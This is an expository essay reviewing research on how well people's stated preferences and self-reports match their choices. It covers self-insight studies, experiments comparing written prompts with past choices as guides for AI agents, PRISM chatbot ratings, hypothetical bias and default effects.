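If, as Nisbett and Wilson claim, people explain their choices with theories that everyone shares, a stranger who sees the same choices should explain them just as well. This prediction is easier to test than the claim itself.

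### Comparing people with observers

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran this test. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, with nine attributes for each option laid out in a table. They then reported how much they had cared about each attribute. They also said whether they had used any of three shortcuts:

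- deciding by a single attribute
- giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about
- noting which option was better on each attribute, but not by how much

The researchers fitted weights and shortcuts to each person's choices. Only 40 per cent of participants seemed to use a weighted sum without shortcuts, though earlier studies had assumed everyone did.

Other people then acted as observers. Each saw all of one participant's choices and tried to report that participant's weights and shortcuts. The researchers paid the observers, but not the participants, for accuracy. The table shows the average correlation between reported and fitted weights.

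| Choices | Participants' own reports | Own reports, without people who used one attribute | Observers' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

About half the participants in the home studies used a single attribute, so they could get a near-perfect correlation just by naming it. The correlations remain high when these participants are excluded. Specialists expected much lower correlations. When Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, their predictions averaged 0.44, and the highest, made by three people, was 0.80.

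Observers did fairly well, so participants may have inferred some of their own weights from their choices. But participants did better than observers, which means they had information that the observers lacked. That information may have been direct awareness of how they were choosing, or private background knowledge, such as remembering how much they hated living in a small flat. The researchers consider background knowledge less likely, because people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, but they can't rule it out.

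People were less reliable at reporting their decision rule. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly identified which shortcuts they had and had not used, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance. Individuals' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-reflection did not predict it. A service therefore can't assume that someone who feels self-aware will report more accurately.

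The experiment made self-report fairly easy. Participants saw every attribute in a table, were told to notice how they were choosing, and reported immediately afterwards. The researchers also randomized the order of the attributes and options, which kept screen position from distorting the fitted weights, but they did not ask whether participants knew about influences of that kind. People may know how they weighed the attributes in a table and still miss the effect of a bright photograph, so Nisbett and Wilson could be right about influences outside the table.

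### Why accurate reports can still disagree with fitted weights

Rakow (2014) points out in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that these studies compare two attempts to describe the same judgements, one by a statistician and one by the person. If the descriptions differ, either could be wrong.

He illustrates this with a formula that used seven attributes to estimate an applicant's chance of a university place. When researchers analysed the formula's estimates as if a person had made them, the regression detected only five of the seven. By the usual standard, a person who used the same formula and reported all seven attributes would be judged to have overestimated the number, so people who seem to make this mistake may sometimes be right.

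Estimation error lowers agreement in a similar way. Suppose the flat-hunter reports her weights perfectly, but only 64 per cent of the variation in the fitted weights reflects her real ones and the rest is estimation error. Her report will then correlate with the fitted weights at √0.64, or 0.80. Morris and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds for this reason.

People who don't use fixed weights also have to misdescribe how they decide if they are asked to report such weights. When Rakow and his co-workers let mental health practitioners choose among descriptions of different decision rules, many chose rules without trade-offs, or rules in which the information they looked for depended on what they had already found.

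The researcher may also measure an attribute differently from how the person thinks of it, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu found in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) for ratings of AI responses. If the flat-hunter says quiet matters, she may mean that she doesn't want to hear the neighbours. A regression that uses traffic noise to measure quiet could give it a weight near zero, even though she described her criterion correctly.

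### Deciding who should receive a kidney

Two studies of kidney allocation, a harder decision, compare several ways for people to report their criteria. For the first, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public. Participants first said which facts about a patient should count. They then made three choices, each between two patients, and explained their reasons as they went. Finally, they rated how well five strategies described their approach, including going with their gut, following if-then rules, and weighting each attribute and adding up the results.

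Many participants said that weighting best described how they decided. But when asked about the weights, they could say only that some attributes counted for more than others. One said, for example, that the chance of a successful transplant counted for more than time on the waiting list or the number of dependants.

Participants' reasons for individual choices were more informative. One participant ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because it was small. The same person considered whether a patient had dependants but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two. Another gave waiting time more weight in the third choice than in the second because the patients in the third were more alike in other respects. Half the participants used thresholds or other adjustments that a plain weighted sum can't represent. Some may have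 been unable to give precise weights because they did not have any.

Another weakness of the general descriptions was that participants often confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy. Four people changed their minds about whether an attribute mattered once they had to give reasons. One had said that a patient's ability to work should not count, then used it as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

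The researchers concluded that people's reasons for particular choices revealed more about how they decided than their general descriptions did. This is plausible, but the reasons may have been more detailed without being more accurate. With only three choices per person, the researchers couldn't fit a model to check the reasons against, and choice blindness experiments show that people can give specific reasons that can't be true.

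The second study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), collected far more choices. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions, each with 60 choices between two patients who had eight attributes each. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to these repeated choices between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

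The 132 people who completed all five sessions also rated how much each attribute had influenced them, ranked the attributes, and could describe their strategy in words if they wished. The researchers compared these reports with the importance of each attribute in models fitted to each person's choices.

Surprisingly, the most consistent people gave ratings that were further from the fitted importance than those of less consistent people. The researchers suggest that consistent people relied on few attributes but still rated several others as relevant. The difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the groups did not differ significantly in how well their rankings or written descriptions matched the fitted importance. These tests only compare the groups, so they do not show that anyone's ranking was accurate.

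The rating scale may account for some of the gap. Suppose someone decides almost entirely by how many years of life a patient would gain. She rates that attribute 3 out of 3 and four others 1. If a researcher rescales her ratings to add up to 100 per cent, years of life gets only 43 per cent, although it settles nearly every choice. She may be right that the other attributes matter a little, for example because she uses them to break ties. Her ratings would still correlate at 0.87 with weights that put everything on years of life, so her self-insight would look good by the measure that Morris and colleagues used.

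People's criteria may also have changed during the study. Models fitted to two sessions tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The people who gave the steadiest answers also came to rely more on their most important attribute. This could reflect fatigue or a more settled view, and the choices alone can't show which. The five sessions spanned a little over eight days on average, so a report at the end could describe the last session well and the first one badly.

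### Recognising weights instead of producing them

Someone who can't put numbers on her criteria may still recognise them. In a recognition test, a researcher shows her several sets of weights, one based on her own judgements and the others on other people's, and asks which is hers. *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992) found that people could often pick out their own. This suggests that part of their difficulty is turning what they know into numbers.

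How much a correct answer shows depends on the alternatives. If the flat-hunter is the only person in the set who puts commuting first, she can pick out her own weights by knowing only that commuting matters most to her. A stricter test would include other people who put commuting first but differ on everything else.

In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to identify their own prescribing policies among those of their colleagues. They were no better at recognising the policies they had stated than the ones researchers had derived from their decisions. The stated policies should have been easier to recognise if the doctors had already had those weights in mind, so they may have worked out the numbers only when asked.

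A service could use a recognition test instead of asking the flat-hunter to approve a single profile. It could show her the profile it inferred alongside two from other customers with the same top criterion, and ask which is hers. If she picks one of the others, either the service has misread her choices or she doesn't know her lesser criteria well.

The evidence is strongest for people's rough accounts of which attributes mattered most, given soon after they chose among options with clearly listed attributes. That evidence comes from three fairly large studies of homes and films, so it may not extend to choices where the attributes are harder to see. The exact weights people report are less reliable, especially for minor attributes. People can probably recognize their criteria more reliably than they can put numbers on them, but the evidence for this is older and less consistent. The reasons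 people give for a single choice help identify possible thresholds and exceptions that a general rating would miss, but the interviews did not test whether those reasons were true. To compare these kinds of report directly, researchers could collect all of them from the same people and see which best predicts those people's later choices.

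## Written instructions compared with choices as a guide for AI systems

If the flat-hunter hands her search to an AI agent, she can write it an instruction or give it a record of the flats she has picked. An instruction can be as precise as she likes, while a handful of choices always fits several explanations. But she may not know her own criteria, or may leave out one that seems too obvious to mention. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and could end up with an extremely long layover.

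### Predicting choices between lotteries

Ellis and Huang compared written instructions with choices in an experiment on risk. Each of 267 US adults made 13 choices between two lotteries, such as a certain sum and a chance of a larger one. They then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent, which would later choose for them, what they preferred. They had to spend at least a minute writing it and could look back at their choices. Later they made 13 new choices. The researchers gave the first 13 choices to one agent and the prompt to another, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and counted how many of the new choices each agent predicted correctly.

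Participants had good reason to write useful prompts because their bonus could come from a lottery an agent picked for them. They did not know that the researchers would grade the agents against their new choices, so they had no reason to make those choices match their prompts.

| What the agent had to go on | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's answers to two easy questions | 68% |
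| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The 3-point lead for choices is small but statistically clear. The prompt added 6 points to the accuracy of an agent given no information about the person, and the choices added 9. Choices also did better on each kind of question. On easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better or paid much more on average, the agent with the choices was right 99 per cent of the time and the agent with the prompt 95 per cent. On hard questions, where the average payments were closer or there were more possible outcomes, the figures were 69 and 66 per cent.

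Answers to two questions were enough to match the prompt when the questions were hard, but not when they were easy. This is expected from the calculation of information gain, because nearly everyone answers an easy question the same way.

A simple formula did as well as the language model. Ellis and Huang fitted an expected-utility model to each person's first 13 choices. It values a lottery at

Σ pᵢ × xᵢ^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ)

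where pᵢ is the probability of winning the amount xᵢ, and ρ measures how much the person dislikes risk. The model turns differences in value into probabilities of choosing each lottery, much like the choice models for flats. It predicted 75 per cent of the new choices, which is statistically indistinguishable from the agent's 74 per cent. Most of what the agent could learn from the choices therefore seems to fit into one or two numbers per person, which helps explain why two answers went so far. Two choices are unlikely to reveal as much about what someone wants in a flat.

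Some people's choices depart from expected utility. Suppose someone prefers $40 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $60. Cutting both probabilities to a quarter leaves a 25 per cent chance of $40 and a 20 per cent chance of $60. Both expected utilities shrink by the same factor, so the preference should stay the same, but many people switch to the chance of $60. The economist Maurice Allais drew attention to reversals of this kind in 1953.

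Ellis and Huang gave each participant four opportunities to show such a reversal. For the quarter of participants who showed none, the two agents predicted choices about equally well. With each additional reversal, accuracy fell by 4.1 points for the agent with the prompt and by 2.6 points for the agent with the choices. The researchers suggest that people who make these reversals have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. Careless answers could also produce reversals, but they should reduce the accuracy of the agent with the choices at least as much, since its evidence would be unreliable too.

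### Why the prompts did worse

The prompts Claude wrote show that text can convey nearly everything the agent learned from the choices. They averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's prompts. Claude used the words "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people did, while people used "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did.

Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty putting their preferences into words. That may be right, but Claude worked out its descriptions from participants' choices, so its success doesn't show that they knew these things about themselves and failed to write them down. The researchers also found that the gap between the two agents was smaller for people whose prompts were closer in meaning to Claude's, but this similarity explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in the gap.

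The quality of the prompts also depends on which AI model writes them. When the researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the prompts it wrote led to 71 per cent accuracy, no better than the prompts people wrote themselves. GPT-5.4 reached 74 per cent with the prompts Claude had written.

The experiment gave choices an advantage because the new questions resembled the earlier ones. Two were earlier questions with the payments multiplied by ten, and the rest were variations on earlier questions or had the same structure with different probabilities. A written rule might be more useful for a different kind of decision, for example if the flat-hunter's agent has to choose a hotel for her.

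### Whether people know which to use

The agent with the choices did better for 46 per cent of participants, the agent with the prompt did better for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. Before making their new choices, participants also decided which of the two kinds of information a further agent would receive. Leaving out ties, 56 per cent picked the kind that proved more accurate, which is not significantly more than half. Most participants acted on their beliefs, since 82 per cent picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other.

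These figures probably exaggerate both how much people differ and how little they know. The agents disagreed on a quarter of the questions, or about three per person, so luck often decided which scored higher. If choices had the same 3-point advantage for everyone and the questions were independent, the prompt would still score higher for about 31 per cent of people and tie for about 22 per cent, which is close to what Ellis and Huang observed. Someone who always predicted that choices would do better would have been right in 62 per cent of the cases without a tie, so 56 per cent is not far below what anyone could reasonably have achieved.

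The same figures show how much combining the two kinds of evidence could improve accuracy. In every 100 questions, the agents agreed on about 75 and were right on about 60 of those. Of the other 25, the agent given the choices was right on about 14 and the agent given the prompt on about 11. A system that always chose the correct agent when the two disagreed would therefore be right on about 85 of the 100 questions.

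An agent given both sources may get none of that gain. When the prompt and the choices indicated different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. If Claude were equally likely to follow the prompt whether it was right or wrong, an agent with both sources would score about 72 per cent, less than one with the choices alone. Ellis and Huang attribute the difference between the models to how their developers trained them, but the experiment did not test this.

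### General priorities and ratings of AI responses

Lotteries have listed payments and probabilities, so there is little doubt about how to measure the options. Qualities such as "helpful" and "factual" are harder to measure. Chen and colleagues examined what this means for stated preferences by reanalysing PRISM, the dataset of conversations with chatbots. Their sample covered 1,396 people and 29,347 responses from 21 language models.

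Before talking to any chatbot, each person used sliders to rate how important factuality, safety, creativity and other attributes of a response were. They then held a median of six conversations. In each one, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the person scored every answer from 1 to 100.

The researchers let the weight that person i gives to attribute k depend on what that person had said about it:

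weight = βₖ + γₖ × Sᵢₖ

Here Sᵢₖ is the importance the person gave the attribute relative to the others, and βₖ is the weight for someone who gave it average importance. γₖ is positive if people who say an attribute matters more also reward it more.

To estimate γₖ, the researchers first used measures of each attribute that software could calculate from the text. For factuality they counted numbers and capitalised words, for safety they counted phrases of caution, and for helpfulness they measured how close the answer was in meaning to the request. Across seven attributes, γ averaged 0.09 rating points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25, so this test detected no relation between people's stated priorities and what they rewarded.

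The test was limited because most of its measures were poor. The count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to how factual people found an answer, and the count of cautious phrases had almost none to how safe they found it. The researchers therefore also measured each model by how other participants had perceived its answers. When the analysis included both kinds of measure, the average γ was 0.85 for other people's perceptions and zero for the text measures. People who gave factuality a high priority tended to favour models that others considered factual.

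When the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong attribute, such as safety with creativity, the average fell from 0.93 to −0.06, so the original result did not just reflect a general liking for good models. The 0.93 comes from an analysis without the text measures. A third measure, which combined text features according to how well they predicted people's perceptions, as in the lens model, gave a result in between.

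The relation is real but weak, at less than one rating point per standard deviation when the scores in a typical conversation spanned 52 points. Perceived attributes are also hard to separate, because a model that people found strong on one usually seemed strong on all of them. After the researchers removed this general impression of quality, the average γ was 0.29.

### Requests about length

Answer length, which the sliders had left out, had the strongest influence on ratings. When two answers to the same message were compared, one that was a standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, other things being equal. Lists and headings raised the score by 1.93 points per standard deviation, and refusals or disclaimers lowered it by 2.14.

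The relative priorities people set on the sliders did not predict how much weight they gave to length, but their written comments did. Participants could leave feedback after each conversation, and the researchers' software found that 7 per cent of them had at least once asked for shorter answers and 24 per cent for longer ones. The weight on length was 0.78 points lower for each standard deviation increase in requests for shorter answers. This relation also held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so people were not simply describing the ratings they had just given.

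A human coder found that the software had missed about four fifths of the requests about length, and that some of the requests it did identify were not real, so the true relation could be stronger or weaker than measured. The contrast is still useful because people using a slider for "helpful" have to summarise many qualities at once, while "please keep it shorter" refers to something that software can count.

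People's stated reasons for preferring a particular answer were less useful for this purpose. These reasons closely followed how well people thought the answer did on the named attribute, but had little relation to the answer's measurable features. Someone who says she chose an answer because it was informative may be reporting her impression correctly, but that impression may depend partly on the answer's length, which she doesn't mention.

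### How little personal information added

The researchers then tested whether any of this helped predict how a person would rank new answers. A model that used the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8 per cent of pairs correctly. The table shows how much each addition changed that figure.

| Added information | Change in held-out accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The person's feedback about length and other features in other conversations | +0.13 |
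| The person's liking for particular models in other conversations | +0.13 |
| The person's written description of what an AI should do | +0.06 |
| Slider priorities, using other people's perceptions of the models | +0.02 |
| Weights estimated from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Slider priorities, using the text features | −0.23 |
| Demographic details and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| No personal information, but a better model of people in general | +1.11 |

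Neither people's words nor their feedback helped much. Only the feedback produced a gain whose 95 per cent interval excluded zero, and the researchers made 12 such comparisons without correcting for their number. So PRISM doesn't show that choices are a better guide than words.

People differed in what they wanted. On the scale the researchers used to compare individuals, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. Someone one standard deviation below the average gives length about a quarter of the average weight, and someone one standard deviation above gives it about 1.7 times the average. But six conversations per person are too few to tell these people apart. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02.

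The weights also depended on the conversation. For example, length counted for more when the subject was controversial. Even an accurate estimate of a single number for each person would not capture this variation.

Chen and colleagues summarise two related studies that also found little benefit. For PRISM-X, Kirk and co-authors brought back 530 of the original participants two years later and found that fine-tuning a language model on one person's preferences was only marginally better than using everyone's. For LiteraryTaste (2025), Chung and co-authors asked 60 readers about their reading preferences, then had each of them choose between 100 pairs of creative texts. The stated preferences were of limited use in modelling the choices. Because each reader made 100 choices, a lack of data is a less likely explanation than it is for PRISM, but the researchers may have measured the preferences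 in a way that didn't match what readers meant by them.

### Where text has done better

Research on recommender systems seems to support the opposite conclusion. These systems usually rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts what someone will like from the ratings, clicks or purchases of people with similar histories. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared this method with predictions based on written profiles of users' preferences. The profiles produced substantially better predictions for users with little history and remained competitive as their histories grew.

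Cruz and colleagues also had a language model turn the text profiles into a table of named features, and the table kept most of the profiles' predictive value. Combining the profiles, the table and the record of past interactions gave the best results, so each must have contained information the others lacked.

An earlier study, *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023), collected people's written descriptions of their preferences along with their ratings of items, and tested whether the descriptions could replace the ratings. It found that the descriptions can compete with ratings when a system has little data about a person.

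These results conflict with those of Ellis and Huang less than they seem to. In many recommender systems, the text is a summary of the user's behaviour rather than an instruction the user wrote. *SteerEval* (2026), which presents a way to test recommenders based on written profiles, reports that most earlier work produced the profiles from reviews or by giving a language model the user's past interactions. Such profiles are more like the prompts that Claude wrote from lottery choices, or the profiles in weights to words, than like the prompts that people wrote themselves. When they predict well, this shows that words are a good format for storing evidence about a person, but not that asking people works better than watching them.

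### Comments on particular items

Even when the user writes the text, its usefulness depends on whether she describes her tastes in general or reacts to something specific. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (2025) compared the two as input to a language model predicting ratings. Reviews of particular items improved the predictions more than general descriptions of the kind used in the 2023 study. On one dataset, adding review text raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.147 for OpenAI's o3 model.

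A review combines a statement with evidence about behaviour. Suppose the flat-hunter writes, "The second flat was lovely, but I could hear the bar downstairs." A system learns that she liked the flat overall, that noise counted against it, and that by noise she means a bar, which could keep the system from measuring traffic by mistake. The statement "I like quiet flats" contains none of these details. A record that she rejected the second flat would show only that something was wrong with it.

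The requests about length in PRISM are similar. People made them in response to answers they had just read, and the requests referred to a feature that software could measure. Ellis and Huang's participants had to write a general rule for lotteries they had not yet seen. They could look back at their choices but did not have to explain any of them.

People can also make accurate statements about items they have not tried. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do. These predictions can't replace written instructions, because the person has to consider each item herself, and someone who uses an agent to find a flat does so to avoid considering every flat in the city.

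Help with writing the instructions may also matter. GATE asked people questions that prompted them to describe their reading tastes, whereas Ellis and Huang gave participants an empty text box.

### How much data each side had

Comparisons between text and choices also depend on the information a system already has. Collaborative filtering cannot recommend much to a new user because it has no history to match with other users'. A language model given her written profile can draw on what it learned about films, books or neighbourhoods in training. If the profile leads to better recommendations, the reason may be the text itself or the model's general knowledge. Ellis and Huang avoided this problem by giving the same language model either the prompt or the choices.

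The amount of evidence per person also varied. Ellis and Huang had 13 choices from each person, and those choices depended largely on attitudes to risk. Thirteen choices can be plenty when one number describes most of the differences between people. In PRISM, people rated about four answers in each of six conversations, but the subject changed every time and the answers differed in many ways at once. Twenty or so ratings can be far too few to estimate a dozen weights that each depend on the situation.

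When a system has few of a person's choices to learn from, it can also use what the person says. In *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, Eichelbeck and colleagues (2026) tested this on rental flats in two large European cities. A language model interviewed the user, and the system first estimated the user's preferences from the interview, then refined the estimate using the user's choices between pairs of flats.

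When the language model set the weights directly from the interview, the results were worse than with a fixed starting point that didn't use the interview. Pairwise accuracy was 25 per cent better when the system treated the model's interpretation of the interview as uncertain. This fits the evidence that people report their rough priorities more reliably than exact weights. Choices can correct a rough first guess if the system doesn't give that guess too much certainty at the start.

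### What counted as success

The studies also measured different things. Ellis and Huang counted correct predictions of single choices. An agent with no information about the person already predicted 65 per cent correctly, which left limited room for either source to improve on it. Chen and colleagues compared each kind of personal information with a model trained on everyone's ratings, which is a harder standard than no information. A profile could outperform an agent with no such information and still add little to what a company already knows about its customers in general.

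Even within PRISM, the result depended on the measure. Weights estimated from a person's own ratings did not help to rank new answers, but they did reduce the error in predicting their scores. Both results can be true because a better estimate of the gap between two scores does not improve a ranking that was already right. An agent that picks one flat needs only the ranking, while a service that messages someone only when a flat is good enough also needs accurate scores.

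### The missing comparison

None of these studies gave the same language model general instructions, comments on particular options, and choices without comments, all from the same people. None gave people equal time to provide each kind of evidence. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, people made 13 choices and wrote for at least a minute, but did not comment on individual lotteries. PRISM contains written descriptions, feedback and ratings, but Chen and colleagues counted certain phrases in the feedback instead of having a language model read it.

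A researcher could start with PRISM, giving one copy of a language model what a person wrote about the ideal AI, a second copy that person's feedback from earlier conversations, and a third the answers and scores from those conversations. Each copy would then predict how the person ranked the answers in the next conversation. This test would be inexpensive, but having only six conversations per person would again limit what it could show.

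In a new experiment, each person could spend five minutes writing instructions for choosing a flat, five minutes commenting on a few flats and five minutes choosing between pairs of flats, with the tasks in random order and different flats in each. A language model would then predict 20 of the person's new choices, using each kind of evidence separately and then all of it together. Ten of these choices would resemble the earlier ones. The other ten would involve something new, such as a different city or a flat to share with a friend, to test whether written instructions predict choices in new situations better than past choices do.

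If two versions of the model disagreed on about a quarter of the questions, as Ellis and Huang's agents did, 300 people would be enough to measure the difference in accuracy to within about 1.3 percentage points. Recording how accuracy rises minute by minute would also be useful, because comments might be the best use of the first minute and choices the best use of the fifth, and a single comparison at the end would not show this.

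## Why stated and revealed preferences diverge

Suppose the flat-hunter tells an agent that she would pay £175 a month to cut ten minutes from her commute, but her choices imply that she would pay £250. She may have understated what the time is worth to her, or something may have pushed her towards flats closer to work than she really wants. The £75 gap is the same in both cases, so to find the cause, a researcher has to change something that matters under only one of the explanations, such as whether she actually has to pay.

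Stated and revealed preferences can diverge because people have limited insight into themselves or false beliefs about the options, both discussed earlier. Other causes distort what people say or what they do, and sometimes people have no settled preference for their statements or choices to reflect.

### Hypothetical bias

When people say how much they would pay for something without having to pay it, the amount often differs from what they would actually pay. Researchers call this difference *hypothetical bias*. They usually express it as the average stated payment divided by the average actual payment, so a ratio of 1.5 means that stated payments are 50% higher on average.

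In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) collected 83 such ratios from 28 studies. The median was 1.35, but a few very large ratios raised the mean to 2.60. Without the largest, 25.08, the mean would be about 2.33.

Other reviews disagree about the size of the bias. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found that people overstated what they would pay by 21 per cent on average across 77 studies. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* puts the ratio of stated to actual willingness to pay at about 2, across 462 observations from 87 studies, and *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* puts it at 3.2 across 159 comparisons. The reviews cover different goods and average the results in different ways. A service that divided every stated price by a standard factor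 would therefore be wrong about many of its customers.

The bias also seems to grow with the sum involved. In Murphy and colleagues' simplest model, people who say they would pay $10 would actually pay about that much, while people who say $32.50 would pay about half that. Few of the studies involved sums close to a month's rent, so the model is of little use for flats.

It is unclear whether asking people to choose instead of naming a price reduces bias. In two reviews, Murphy and colleagues found less bias with choices, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found that prices inferred from hypothetical choices were about 10 percentage points more biased than direct answers. These results may conflict less than they appear to, because Murphy and colleagues counted a yes-or-no question about a single price as a choice, while Schmidt and Bijmolt counted it as a direct question.

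A choice between two flats on a screen is also hypothetical until someone signs a lease. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed nearly 60 articles that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones. In many of them, people overstated how likely they were to buy, or how much they would pay in total, but not how much of one attribute they would trade for another. In an early experiment with steaks, for example, people overstated how likely they were to buy one, but their hypothetical choices gave about the right price differences between steaks. The flat-hunter's choice between two imaginary flats is therefore probably better evidence than her answer about whether she would move.

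For travel time, the bias often runs the other way. Haghani and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment whose hypothetical and real versions differed only in that people in the real one actually waited and received the money. In the hypothetical version, people valued their time at 70 per cent of what they did in the real one. Studies of road tolls in the United States and Denmark also found that people understated what they would pay to save time, although some other transport studies found the opposite.

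The flat-hunter's £175 is 70 per cent of £250, so a bias of this size could explain her whole gap. To test this, the service would need to see her face the same trade-off with and without consequences. It can't make her rent a flat at random, but it could check which flats she gives up an afternoon to view.

### The wish to look good

People may also overstate how much they care about things that reflect well on them. Haghani and colleagues describe an experiment by Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter in which some people considered contributing to a wildlife campaign and others a voucher for themselves. Hypothetical answers significantly exceeded real payments for the campaign, but not for the voucher. A study by Taylor and colleagues likewise found more of this bias for planting trees in public spaces than for a private good. Carelessness with imaginary money alone would not explain these differences,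 because it should affect both kinds of good about equally.

Suppose the flat-hunter says she would pay £100 more a month for a low-energy building and £50 more for a balcony. If she overstates both by the same proportion, the likely cause is that she isn't spending real money. If she overstates only the first, she may be trying to look good. Letting her answer anonymously would reduce the overstatement if she wants to impress other people, but not if she wants to think well of herself. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter point out that wanting to think well of oneself can inflate real payments too, since a person who gives to wildlife may be paying partly for a better opinion of herself.

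Some people misstate their preferences on purpose to get a better result. A renter who suspects that a service will pass her budget to landlords has a reason to understate it. If this explanation is right, her answer will change when she learns who will see it.

### Defaults, inattention, inexperience and marketing

Economists have often treated choices as a guide to people's interests. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from "normative" ones, which represent a person's actual interests, and describes conditions that make the two more likely to differ. The table lists several of these conditions in adapted form.

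| Influence on the choice | Where it pushes people | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| A default | Towards whatever happens if they do nothing | Change the default, or make everyone answer |
| Inattention and complexity | Towards simple options, and away from attributes that are hard to see | Show the attribute plainly and see whether choices change |
| Inexperience | Towards mistakes, in no fixed direction | See whether choices change after people live with the results |
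| Marketing | Towards whatever the seller promotes | Hide the brand or the sales material |

The clearest case comes from four American companies that changed how employees joined their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, 25 to 43 per cent had joined six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled everyone automatically and let them opt out, 86 to 96 per cent were members after six months. The change raised membership by 50 to 67 percentage points.

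If the employees hired before and after the change were otherwise alike, at least half of them ended up with whichever outcome required no action, so their membership is almost no evidence of whether they wanted to save. An analyst with records from only one period could easily have concluded that most employees disliked the plan or that nearly all of them liked it, depending on the period.

Another company required new employees to choose within 30 days whether to join its savings plan. Enrolment was between the levels under the two defaults, slightly nearer to the level under automatic enrolment. If the employees chose carefully, this suggests that the people who wanted to save but didn't enrol under the sign-up rule outnumbered those who were enrolled automatically but didn't want to save.

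At another company, two thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Inertia is a good explanation, given how strongly defaults affect whether people join savings plans. But people also feel they ought to want to save, so the employees may have overstated how much they wanted to.

Credit cards show the effect of inexperience. New cardholders paid four times as much in fees as people who had held a card for at least four years, and paying a fee made someone a third less likely to pay it again the next month. Most new cardholders evidently hadn't decided that paying late was worth the fee. The flat-hunter gets much less of this feedback, because she might rent a new flat only once every few years.

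Other people's influence is harder to classify as a mistake. Fees for funds that track the same American share index differ by a factor of ten, and Beshears and colleagues attribute this partly to marketing, since differences in service do not explain it. Investors who pay the higher fee presumably gain nothing from the brand. However, Beshears and colleagues also mention people who buy Coke but prefer Pepsi when they can't see which is which. If these people enjoy a drink more when it comes out of a Coke bottle, buying Coke may be the right choice for them, even though the brand influences it.

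### Scrolling for longer and enjoying it less

People also make choices on impulse that they would not make on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, even though the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away.

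Their model divides a user into an impulsive side and a deliberate side, and assumes that the deliberate side's preferences are the real ones. Suppose the flat-hunter is scrolling through listings on a property app. After each listing, one of two things happens:

- With probability p, the listing appeals to her impulsive side, and she scrolls to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.
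- Otherwise, her deliberate side decides whether to stay.

After each listing, there is also a probability q that her deliberate side still wants more. Each listing is worth v to her on average until that side has had enough, and nothing afterward. Every listing also takes time she could have spent on something else worth W to her.

On average, she wants to see 1/(1 − q) listings and gains v − W from each. She then keeps scrolling only for as long as her impulsive side holds her there, which adds an average of p/(1 − p) listings and costs her W for each. So

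session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Raising p therefore makes the session longer and the benefit smaller. The table uses v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness, p | Average number of listings she views | Her benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, she knows a visit would leave her 1.5 worse off, so she stops opening the app. A company that tracked only session length would see steady improvement until she abruptly left.

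The company can't tell from session length alone whether it is helping her. If p is 0 and the app shows listings that hold her deliberate interest longer, raising q to 0.93, she also views about 14 listings, but her benefit is about 28 instead of 1.

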